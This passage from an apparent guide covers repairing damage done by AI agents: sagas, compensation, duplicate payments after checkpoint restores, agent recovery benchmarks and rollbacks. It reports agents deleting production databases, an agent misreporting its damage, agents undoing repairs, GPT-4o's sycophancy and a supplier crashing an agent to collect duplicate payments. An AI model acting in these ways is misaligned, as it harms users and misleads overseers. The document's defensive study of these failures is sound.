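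First-hand accounts from both companies agree that Railway restored the deleted database. The claim that it restored "all" the data comes from Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, and no outside party seems to have checked it. He also doesn't explain how the recovered database was combined with the bookings that Crane and his customers had re-entered over the weekend. Simply replacing the stopgap database with the recovered one would have erased those bookings.

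Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of a fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an API that deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, and now delays the deletion of backups too.

Other customers can't count on the same recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about a volume deleted through the same interface on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Perhaps the employee didn't know what the disaster backups could do, or perhaps Railway made a special effort for Crane, whose post had millions of views. After the PocketOS recovery, the customer docrocket-mad asked for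 help with another accidental deletion in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, and was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups. The customer pointed to Abdelwahab's article and asked for an engineer to look at the case.

### Backups the agent can't reach

Lemkin and Crane both recovered their data from copies that the agent hadn't destroyed, but neither had known beforehand that those copies would be available. Birch can keep at least one backup of its own in a separate account, preferably with another company. No password or token for that account should be on a machine the agent can read. This matters because PocketOS had never given its agent the Railway token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered narrower tokens,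 but its website didn't make that option obvious.

The program that makes the backups should be able to add new copies but not delete old ones. Otherwise an agent that gets its password can destroy the backups as well as the data. Birch also needs to keep the copies for longer than it usually takes to notice a fault, because a backup made on Tuesday contains Tuesday's wrong amounts. Birch should also limit who can restore a backup. Replit lets only people who can already edit the database do this. At Birch, the engineer and a deputy would be enough.

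An untested backup may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable. Railway's guide advises customers to supplement its backups with *logical dumps*, exported copies of a database's contents that customers control and can easily test. Every three months, the engineer could load Birch's latest copy on a separate machine, compare 20 ledger entries with the live system and time the work. The controller should know how long this takes before deciding how many days of invoices the clerks must be ready to handle by hand.

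## Compensating for actions that cannot be undone

When Birch's engineer held the payment queue on the Friday, clerks could cancel the 70 wrong payments still in it. The other 110 had already gone to the bank, and the agent had emailed the suppliers a notice of each one. Restoring Birch's own records from a backup cannot reverse those payments or unsend the emails.

A disclosure is often harder to repair than a wrong payment or notice. If the agent sends one supplier another's price list, Birch can ask the recipient to delete it but can't check that they did, or make them forget the prices. Repair is easier when Birch can replace the secret. Changing a leaked password takes minutes and makes the old one useless, but Birch has no such fix for an employee's medical history.

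Zhai and colleagues argue that only changing the tools or the order of work can make such repairs easier. For example, Birch could use a bank connection with a cancel function or leave the irreversible steps until last.

### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a way to handle long tasks in databases. A saga divides the task into steps T1 to Tn, each of which takes permanent effect as soon as it finishes. Each step is paired with a compensating action, C1 to Cn. If the task fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensating actions backwards:

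T1, T2, …, T*k*, C*k*, C*k*−1, …, C1

Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992) formalize the saga in *ACTA*. In their version, the last step has no compensating action because the saga is complete once that step finishes.

Suppose Birch's agent takes on a new supplier. It opens an account for the supplier in the ledger (T1), pays a $2,000 deposit (T2), places an order (T3) and then fails to book a delivery (T4). Birch should first cancel the order (C3), then get the deposit back (C2) and then close the account (C1). If it closed the account first, it would have nowhere to record the refund. If it asked for the deposit before cancelling the order, the supplier could reasonably refuse. Later steps usually rely on earlier ones, so it is safest to compensate for the later ones first. Steps that don't depend on each other can be compensated for in any sequence. The 110 wrong payments are independent,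 so Birch can start with the most urgent.

Those payments also differ from the failed delivery in that version 14 finished every step without an error. Each saga was therefore complete, and the original model has no way to reverse a completed saga. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, extend compensation to cases where the system detected no error and people found a reason to reverse the work only later.

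### What compensation leaves behind

Compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state, because other people may have acted in the meantime. Korth and colleagues give the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. One customer books the last five. Another tries to book three but can't, because the flight is full. The first customer then cancels, which brings the number of reserved seats back to 95. If the first customer had never booked, the second would have got their three seats, and 98 would be reserved.

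They call compensation *sound* if the result is the same as if the mistaken action and its compensation had never happened. They prove that this holds if the compensating operations and everyone else's operations give the same result in either order. Addition and subtraction meet this condition. If the agent adds $85,000 too much to a supplier's total, a clerk adds a genuine $2,000, and Birch then subtracts the $85,000, the total is correct. A decision that someone based on the wrong total, such as refusing an order, may not meet it.

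A compensating action can also fail. Korth and colleagues require compensation to finish once it has begun. A database can meet this requirement by retrying until it succeeds, but a supplier can refuse. They also exclude what they call "real" actions, such as dispensing money or firing a missile. Birch can therefore use the theory to decide what to record and in what order to work, but not to guarantee that the money will come back.

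Birch's procedure has to specify what happens when a compensation fails. The software could retry it three times and then pass it to a named person, with a note of which steps are done and which are not. That person decides whether the remaining steps still make sense. For instance, if the new supplier keeps the $2,000 deposit, Birch should leave the account open because the ledger still has to show the debt.

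### The 110 wrong payments

Of the 110 payments, 80 were too small, by $200,000 in total, and 30 were too large, by $600,000.

| What went wrong | Compensating action | Who approves it | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 payments too small | Pay the difference and any late fee | The controller, for the whole list, after a second clerk has checked it | A debt that Birch still owes |
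| 30 payments too large | Ask for a refund, or agree a credit against future invoices | The accounts manager for each request, and the controller for each credit | A debt that the supplier owes, or a loss |
| 110 wrong notices | Send a correction with the right amount and what will happen next | The accounts manager, who reads the standard text and every refund request | A supplier who may still rely on the first notice |

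Software can calculate the differences and draft the messages. But Birch can't take back a top-up payment, so a person should approve each one before it goes out. Someone should also check whether a clerk has already paid the difference to a supplier who complained.

The top-up should be calculated in the invoice's currency. Birch paid $10,000 on the £10,000 invoice. At $1.30 to the pound, that covered £7,692 and left £2,308 unpaid. If the pound has since risen to $1.32, the remainder costs $3,046, which is $46 more than at the original rate.

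A refund request needs more care than a top-up, because an unexpected email asking for $85,000 looks like fraud. A clerk should call the supplier first, and Birch should ask for the money to go back to the account it came from. Birch can also ask the bank to recall the payment, though the bank may need the recipient's consent.

A credit saves the supplier from sending money back, but Birch benefits only if it keeps buying. The Mexican supplier's invoices are usually about $5,000, so at one invoice a month, Birch would take 17 months to use up an $85,000 credit. If the supplier went bankrupt first, Birch would lose whatever was left.

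Suppose suppliers refund $430,000, agree to credit $110,000 and refuse to return the last $60,000. Birch could deduct the $60,000 from later invoices if its contracts allow that, or go to court. Many legal systems let a payer reclaim money paid by mistake, although the claim may fail if the recipient has spent it in good faith. If the debt is small, legal fees would exceed it, and the controller may write it off or claim it from the software company. Until then the ledger should show the money as owed, since deleting the entry would hide the loss.

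### When an agent pays twice

A repair can create a new error if the program performs it more than once, for example by resending a top-up payment because the bank's confirmation got lost.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with a *unique request identifier*, a code the sender attaches to each request. The bank records the codes it has acted on. If a code arrives again, the bank returns its earlier answer without paying again.

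That protection relies on the repeated request carrying the same code, and a language model may not reproduce it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes up a code, transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it has no record of the payment. It sends the request again with a new code, and the bank treats this as a new payment and transfers another $500.

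Researchers tested whether restoring a checkpoint causes duplicate payments, using a coding agent and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate identifiers. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 trials without one did. With so few trials and only one model, the test shows that the fault is real but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers also collected complaints from users of 12 agent products, including reports of emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. None of the products guaranteed that an external action would happen exactly once.

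A dishonest supplier could exploit this if Birch's agent uses the supplier's own service to confirm receipts. The supplier could send a reply that crashes the agent just after a payment, and collect again each time the agent restarts. Every payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

The same experiment tested single-use approvals. Suppose a manager approves one refund, the agent pays it, and someone restores the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent then has an unused approval again and could use it to refund a different customer. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine, but every attempt failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

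Birch can prevent many duplicates by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, build the identifier from the supplier, the invoice number and the purpose, such as "invoice 4471, first top-up". A restored agent would then send the same identifier as before. The bank should reject a known identifier that arrives with a different amount, and Birch should ask how long the bank keeps identifiers on record. This won't help if the agent misreads the invoice number or if it uses an email system that doesn't check for duplicates.

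For those cases Birch needs a permanent log of outside effects, stored where restoring the agent can't erase it. ACRFence, a design for such a log, sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as timestamps and focusing on the amount and the recipient. If the request repeats an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer without repeating the action. If the request differs, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new line of work. If the request would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence alerts the agent.

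Zheng and colleagues have tested the problem but haven't built the remedy. The comparing model could also make mistakes, for example by treating this month's rent as a repeat of last month's. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) goes further in its testing, measuring how five agent frameworks and three storage systems behave when an agent resumes, and includes a working repair for the software that saves and loads checkpoints. Whichever product Birch uses, the engineer can test it on a copy of the system by restoring the agent to just before a test payment and counting the payments that arrive.

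### Robust Agent Compensation

A saga's designer writes down the steps and their compensating actions in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) therefore build the saga from a log. RAC is software that developers add to an existing agent, where it intercepts every tool call.

1. Before each tool call, RAC writes the tool, its inputs and the status "pending" to a transaction log. Afterwards it adds the result and marks the call as completed or failed.
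2. If a call fails for a reason that may be temporary, RAC waits and tries again. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
3. If both attempts fail, RAC takes the completed actions from the log, works out which depended on which, and sorts them so that the dependent ones come first.
4. For each action, it finds the *compensator*, the tool that reverses it. For "book flight" this is "cancel flight". RAC takes the inputs, such as the booking reference, from the logged call and runs the compensator.
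5. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context. An agent that was about to charge a customer for changing a booking can then see that RAC has reversed the change, and leave out the fee.

Developers can name a compensator themselves, or a tool's maker can declare one in the tool's description. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to find one. In the new supplier example, RAC would first retry the delivery booking and look for another courier. If neither worked, it would cancel the order, request the deposit back and close the account.

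RAC's most dangerous assumption is that a tool without a compensator has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error for every such tool would block harmless actions, such as printing text on a screen, which nothing can reverse. But no tool can unsend an email either, so RAC would skip the email when rolling back. Birch could avoid this by naming "send correction" as the compensator for "send email".

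RAC also reverses everything in the log. If it treated 440 payments as one task and the last one failed, it would try to recover the 330 correct payments too, so Birch should make each invoice a separate task. If a compensator fails, the published algorithm stops and reports the error, leaving any earlier actions in place for a person to sort out. It has no step for a person to approve a refund or a new payment, so Birch would have to build one into the tools. RAC normally starts when something fails, though developers can also describe errors for it to look for in results. Without such a check, it would have marked all 110 wrong payments as completed.

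Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions for recovering from failures, and SagaLLM, a system that plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand. On customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, RAC and SagaLLM both scored at least 99%, but handing the customer to a person could count as success. RAC actually finished 99% of the tasks, while SagaLLM finished 2%. RAC also used about 75% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

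They then added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention, and ran each three times. In the third, which is the closest to a saga, the agent books flights for three people, the last booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
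| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third flight booking fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

These runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. With the stronger GPT-5.4, the ordinary agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, but every method, including RAC, failed the flight problem in all three. Perera and colleagues attribute the cases where the stronger model did worse to invented information, and say that firm conclusions need more tests.

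Three runs are too few to rank the methods. The published SagaLLM code also didn't work, so the researchers compared RAC with a version they had repaired. They report RAC's result on another problem inconsistently, as three successes in one place and one in another. All these tests used simulated tools. The results support keeping the log and the order of compensation outside the model, but they are poor evidence that RAC could recover money from a reluctant supplier.

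### Holding payments before they leave

The scheduler had been sending payments for 22 hours when the clerk noticed the fault. A ten-hour delay would have kept 50 of the 110 wrong payments in the queue, where clerks could still cancel them, and a 24-hour delay would have kept all of them there.

The hold also delays every correct payment. Suppose it makes Birch pay two of its 200 daily invoices late, at $50 each. Over 250 working days a year, that costs $25,000. A fault like version 14's costs the $60,000 that suppliers never returned, plus perhaps $4,400 in staff time, at an hour for each of the 110 payments and $40 an hour. On these figures, the hold is worth its cost if such a fault happens more than about once every two and a half years. Birch can reduce that cost by queuing each payment a day earlier, so that only invoices already due when they arrive are paid late.

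A hold helps only if someone compares the payments with the purchase orders before it ends. The email to suppliers should wait with the payment, or they will hear about money that Birch then decides not to send. Some actions can't be held, such as a request whose answer the agent needs before it can continue.

A stricter approach is to block any action that cannot be adequately reversed or compensated for. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a score from 0 to 1 before the agent takes it. For an action that needs compensation, the score is *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *w* is the rule writer's confidence in the rule and *loss* stands for costs such as a cancellation fee. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.8. With full confidence, an action with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7 and is blocked. A sequence of actions gets the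 score of its lowest-scoring step. An action with an outside effect that nothing can reverse scores 0, so if Birch's rules put emails in that group, POLAR would block every payment notice.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of customer-service work. POLAR improved the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks with POLAR, but the model that had scored highest on them without it fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The same model fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. The scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented, but they show that refusing actions can make results much worse when the agent is usually right. A hold should do less damage, because a correct payment still goes out a day later.

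## How well AI agents repair their own mistakes

Birch now has to repair 180 wrong ledger entries, 110 wrong payments and 110 wrong notices. This would take its clerks days. An AI agent could read the logs and start immediately, so somebody will suggest using one.

Version 14 can't make the repairs, because it would make the same mistakes again. Birch could run version 13 in the same agent, with its memory and working context intact, or give the logs to a separate agent. The first option keeps the full history, but that history includes the wrong amounts. *Position Matters More Than Channel* reports experiments in which models changed their answers less often when they could see an earlier one. A separate agent starts without the earlier answers, and Birch can give it narrower access.

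### Whether agents fix errors without help

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, studied errors that agents had made on their own. They had ten models attempt 487 ordinary tasks and looked for moments when an agent had just made a wrong change, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. In that example, the phone company's software reported success, so the agent had no warning of the mistake.

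The researchers saved 129 of these moments. Thirty-eight came from telecoms and banking tasks with a simulated customer, 37 from series of scripted requests, and 54 from tasks in personal apps. Twelve models then continued from the saved moments with four levels of help, for 5,760 runs in all.

Each run received separate scores for correcting the error, leaving other protected data intact and finishing the task. A complete recovery required all three. In runs with a customer, the agent also had to fulfill the customer's request, follow company policy, make no false claims and tell them about the error.

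| What the model was given | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, did best. It didn't run the personal-app tasks, so its figures cover fewer errors than those of most other models.

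The rates also include 15 errors that were impossible to fix and 57 for which the researchers didn't know whether a fix existed. On the 37 customer-service and scripted errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries when it had a plan. Half of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested five agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They stopped a successful run partway, had the same model take a wrong step, and checked whether it returned to the earlier state. A recovery counted as successful only if the screen matched the earlier one and replaying the rest of the original run completed the task.

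With at most two steps and no instruction to go back, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 27% of the time on Linux tasks, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 18% of the time. With up to ten steps, the rates fell to 6% and 5%. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained specifically to operate computers, averaged less than 1% in the main experiment, and between 0.9% and 2% when the researchers repeated it on three sets of tasks. The researchers suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back.

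Even an agent that fixed its mistake would fail this test if it did so by carrying on from the wrong screen. The rates may have fallen because extra steps give an agent more chances to move on with the task. The results are therefore better evidence of how well agents return to an earlier state than of how well they repair mistakes in general.

### Whether instructions and plans help

In SecondChance, telling a model that it had made an error, or even where, made little difference. A plan helped more because it described what the action had changed, how to undo it and when to involve the customer. At Birch, an instruction like "Some ledger entries are wrong, please fix them" would therefore probably achieve little. An instruction like "Restore this entry to $5,000 if it still shows $90,000" should work better, but a program could carry out an instruction that exact without a language model.

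A plan didn't ensure that the agent finished the job. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten errors in the customer-service tasks but completed no recoveries, because it never fulfilled the customer's original request. An agent at Birch might similarly correct a ledger entry but leave the supplier unpaid.

Instructions helped the desktop agents too. When Bang and colleagues told them to go back and showed them the earlier screen, their success rate rose by an average of about 18 percentage points. But trying to go back could also make the final result worse. In complete tasks with recovery attempts added, Qwen3.5-9B went from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. These averages come from only two runs per model, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

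Some repairs require choosing between several reasonable plans. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BackBench, a test with 50 scenarios in which the harm has already happened and the agent has either 15 or 50 steps to repair it. In one scenario, an agent has posted confidential employee data in a public chat channel. A good repair deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and explains the mistake to the people concerned.

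Researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with two versions that first drafted ten repair plans. In the first version, GPT-4.1 chose a plan using a list of eight qualities, including speed and avoiding new harm. In the second, a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons of plans made the choice. People then judged pairs of finished repairs. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the first version's repairs to those of the unguided model 61% of the time, and the second version's 67% of the time.

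People could prefer one repair to the other even if neither removed the harm. Unlike the guided model, the unguided one didn't draft ten plans, so some of the improvement may come from planning rather than from the human guidance. Most importantly, people disagreed about what a good repair was. When two people compared the same plans, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.15 out of 1.

On average, people favoured quick, narrow repairs over thorough ones. Birch's controller may want thorough repairs to the accounts, so the procedure should specify which kind to prioritise before an agent chooses a plan.

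### What the surrounding software contributes

An agent that is good at a task may still be bad at recovering from a fault in it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately on twelve tasks, including renewing a subscription and making a wire transfer. Each task was run twice from the same starting conditions. One run had no faults, but in the other the connection broke after a change had taken effect and before the agent received confirmation.

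If an agent can't do the task even without a fault, its failure in the second run reveals nothing about recovery. The researchers therefore calculated

conditional recovery rate = pairs with success in both runs ÷ pairs with success in the fault-free run

The main study tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one fault-free run and one run with a fault. The models succeeded in 2,406 of the fault-free runs (83.54%), and in 1,124 of those 2,406 pairs (46.72%) they also recovered from the fault. When the software just repeated the request after an error, 53.33% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

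Newer models didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together succeeded in 79% of fault-free runs, but recovered in only 21% of the relevant pairs with simple retries. Adding a unique identifier to each request raised recovery to only 33%, because some of the receiving services didn't use the identifiers to reject repeats. When the researchers made every service do so, recovery with the same models rose to 97.24% and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid responses from the models.

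The best method also depended on when the fault occurred. If the connection failed before anything had changed, simple retries recovered 78% of the pairs. If it failed halfway through a change with several parts, neither retries nor identifiers recovered any of the four tasks tested. Checking what had happened and then trying again worked every time on one of those tasks and never on the other three. In one of the failures, a leftover lock file kept blocking the work. An agent therefore needs both a way to see a half-finished change and a permitted way to clean it up.

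*STRATUS*, which its developers presented in 2025, uses agents to repair failures in cloud computing systems. According to Kang and colleagues, the system saves a checkpoint before trying each fix a model proposes, and it records the actions it takes. It then measures the severity of the failure to determine whether to keep the fix. If the fix has made things worse, an "Undo Agent" reverses the recorded actions, starting with the latest, and the system can try another fix.

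In its developers' own tests, *STRATUS* succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, finds that the evidence for agent practices of this kind comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. The method also protects only against harm that the severity score measures. Birch could use the total gap between its ledger and its purchase orders as a score, but an email to the wrong supplier wouldn't change that score.

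*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* divides the work in a similar way. Software saves the environment and the agent's context before every action. When the agent requests a rollback, a separate review step, also run by a language model, must approve it before anything changes. Another step then looks for the latest saved state without the problem. Regular reviews can also catch errors the agent hasn't noticed. Across three sets of long tasks, the method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points. The software could restore those test environments, but Birch can't restore a supplier's bank account.

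Bang and colleagues also tried restoring an earlier state for the agent. On tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, they replayed its recorded actions up to a point before the failure and let it continue. With only a few attempts allowed, it completed more tasks this way than by starting over. EvoCUA-32B could therefore make good use of an earlier state that software had restored, even though it could hardly ever return to one on its own.

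### Why the scores are not comparable

These results can't be combined into a ranking of agents. Llama-3.1-8B was tested in two of the studies. Its conditional recovery rate was 44.5% on the ten UndoBench tasks used to compare the two Llama models, but its complete recovery rate in SecondChance was 0% after rounding, even with a plan. In UndoBench, the agent received an error message when the connection failed, whereas in SecondChance it inherited a silent error and had to meet several other conditions besides correcting it.

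The desktop tests required a return to one exact state, while BackBench recorded which of two repairs people preferred. The models ranged from small free ones to recent commercial ones, and all four studies used simulated environments. Deployers should therefore test the agent they plan to use on copies of their own records, with the kinds of damage they expect.

The studies also don't show whether the agent that made the error should repair it. Most of the SecondChance models continued from another model's work, while the desktop agents had to undo a step taken by the same model, and neither study compared the two arrangements. For Birch, the reasons to use a separate agent are therefore that it has narrower access and that its context doesn't contain the old answers.

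### What Birch can delegate

If someone can write down the correct result of a repair in advance, a fixed script should do the repair, because it does the same thing every time. An agent is more useful for reading and drafting, where the input varies and a person can reject a bad suggestion.

| Work | Agent | Fixed script | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 wrong ledger entries that nobody has edited | None | Restores the old content if the entry hasn't changed | Approves the script and the list |
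| 35 entries that staff have edited | Suggests what to keep, with reasons | Saves the current content first | Decides on each entry |
| Top-up payments | None | Calculates them and sends each one once | Approves them before they leave |
| Refund requests and correction notices | Drafts the text | Fills in amounts from the confirmed list | Approves the text and calls the supplier about refunds |
| Search for further damage | Reads logs and saved notes, and suggests leads | Compares records across systems | Confirms each lead |

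The agent can do all of this with read access to the logs and a place to put its suggestions. It doesn't need permission to change the ledger or use the bank. If it's wrong, Birch has a bad suggestion but no new errors in the ledger.

Delegation saves time only if the agent is right often enough. Let *m* be the time to do a repair by hand, *c* the time to check the agent's version and *p* the chance that it's right. With the agent, the average time per item is *c* + (1 − *p*) × *m*, because someone must check every item and redo the failures. This is less than *m* if

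*p* > *c* ÷ *m*

A clerk needs five minutes to deal with each of the 35 edited entries. If checking a suggestion takes two minutes, the agent saves time only if it is right more than 40% of the time. At 50%, the clerk would spend about 158 minutes on the 35 entries instead of 175, a saving that hardly justifies setting up the agent. At 90%, the clerk would spend about 88 minutes.

The best SecondChance result was 54%, with a plan and a known fix. That would pass this threshold, but the same model's overall rate of 27% would not. Neither figure predicts success on ledger entries, so Birch should measure *p* on a copy of its own ledger.

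The formula also leaves out any damage from a failed attempt. In the personal-app tasks, plans led to 25 corrections, four of which damaged data that the agent should have left alone. This is another reason to have the agent suggest changes rather than make them.

### When the agent reports that the damage is repaired

Suppose Birch still lets an agent make some of the repairs, and the agent reports that all 180 entries are now correct. The clerks can't rely on this report, because an agent can be wrong about whether a repair has worked, just as Replit's agent was wrong about whether its damage was recoverable. In one of the desktop tests, a model acted as if a font menu were open when a terminal window was covering the screen.

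An agent can finish the original task without repairing the damage. In the personal-app tasks, 84 runs passed the ordinary test of task success, but 40 of them left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

Admitting an error is a separate ability from fixing it. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its customer-service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of these runs but corrected it in none. An agent's apology is a useful early warning, but a missing apology is very weak evidence that the agent made no error.

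Agents also sometimes undo a repair. On the scripted tasks, models with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs and later reversed the correction in 13 of them. When the researchers made the correction themselves before handing over, agents still undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. Birch should therefore remove an agent's write access when the agent reports that it's finished, and only then check the results.

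The check should cover all 180 entries rather than a sample, since Birch already has the correct amounts from its search and a script can compare them in seconds. The check should also list every other change the agent's account made during the repair, because comparing only the 180 would miss new damage to the other 3,820 entries.

To check payments and emails, the clerks should use the bank's list and the mail server's log rather than the agent's account of what it sent. A sent email shows only that the supplier was told, so someone still has to follow up each refund. Birch can keep the agent's report with the other incident records, but should mark an item as repaired only when the ledger, the bank or the supplier confirms it.

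## Putting the tool back into service

While the agent is off, Birch's clerks pay the urgent invoices by hand and the rest pile up, so somebody will want to reinstall version 13 as soon as the repairs are done. Version 13 read pesos correctly before, but more than the program determines whether it will behave the same way again.

### What a version includes

An agent's behaviour depends on several parts, and each can change separately. If Birch restores only some of them, it may get a combination nobody has tested.

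| Part | Example at Birch | What can go wrong in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that reads the invoice | The provider may have changed or retired it |
| Prompt | Written instructions on how to read currency signs | Version 13 may misapply an instruction written for version 14 |
| Settings | The largest payment the agent may make alone | A setting may mean something else to the older program |
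| Tool permissions | Access to the ledger, the bank and the mail system | The older version may get powers nobody tested it with |
| Reference data | Exchange rates and suppliers' bank details | Out-of-date data causes new errors |

Birch should keep dated copies of all five but normally restore only the first four. Restoring the fifth would bring back last month's exchange rates, and the tool would then pay foreign suppliers the wrong amounts even if version 13 itself worked correctly.

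AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises companies to record each version's number, author, changes, and test results. It also warns against skipping tests for a new prompt just because the code hasn't changed.

### Choosing the version to return to

A *known-good version* is the version a company has tested and formally chosen to return to. It may not be the previous version. For example, if the software company released version 14.0 on Monday morning and 14.1 an hour later, both with the currency fault, rolling back from 14.1 to 14.0 would not remove the fault. AWS tells companies to designate a known-good version in advance so that nobody has to search for a stable one during an incident.

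A version can also stop being known-good. Version 13 may have a security weakness that version 14 fixed, or be unable to read an invoice format that suppliers have since adopted. Birch should review its choice whenever something the tool depends on changes.

AWS recommends automating the rollback, restoring the baseline in under five minutes and rehearsing every quarter. AWS is a vendor and gives no data to support the five-minute figure. Speed matters most if the tool keeps running during the rollback. Once Birch has held its payment queue, spending an extra hour checking the version does little harm.

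Sometimes the old version can't be restored because the model it relies on has been retired. Google Cloud, for example, lists a retirement date of no earlier than 8 June 2027 for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. If version 13's model has been retired by its maker, reinstalling the program won't bring the model back. The software company could connect version 13 to a newer model, such as the one in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but Birch should treat the result as a new version and test it from the start. Both steps are better done before the retirement date, while Birch can still compare the two models. If no replacement passes, Birch has to keep paying by hand or find another tool.

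### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

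OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, though none measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. A staged release would not necessarily have helped, since the approval of users in the small trial persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

OpenAI could roll back the update once it knew which release had introduced the fault, but it needed to know the cause to prevent another fault. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that staff were still testing further fixes after the rollback, including changes to training.

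The rollback also didn't change old conversations. If the model had encouraged someone to send an angry letter on Saturday, restoring the earlier version on Tuesday didn't retract the letter or tell the sender that the advice was poor. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes trying to contact people who had relied on such answers. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, finding them would have been far harder than Alder's search among 20 clerks.

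### Knight Capital, August 2012

Rolling back can also make a fault worse. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes, and eventually lost more than $460 million on them. Its trading software did not use AI. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock-market regulator.

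Knight sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges through eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, a change to the program disabled the part that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code to replace Power Peg but missed one server. The new code also reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

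When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that Knight had already filled. Staff tried to find the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, so the setting switched on Power Peg there too. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

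The SEC doesn't estimate how much of the loss the rollback caused. Knight's new code was working, and the fault came from the one server that lacked it. Suspecting the newest change was still reasonable, and with version 14 it would have been right. Disconnecting all eight servers from the market before rolling back would have prevented further trades whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff during such an incident, and that its technicians needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the regulator's press release (SEC, 2013).

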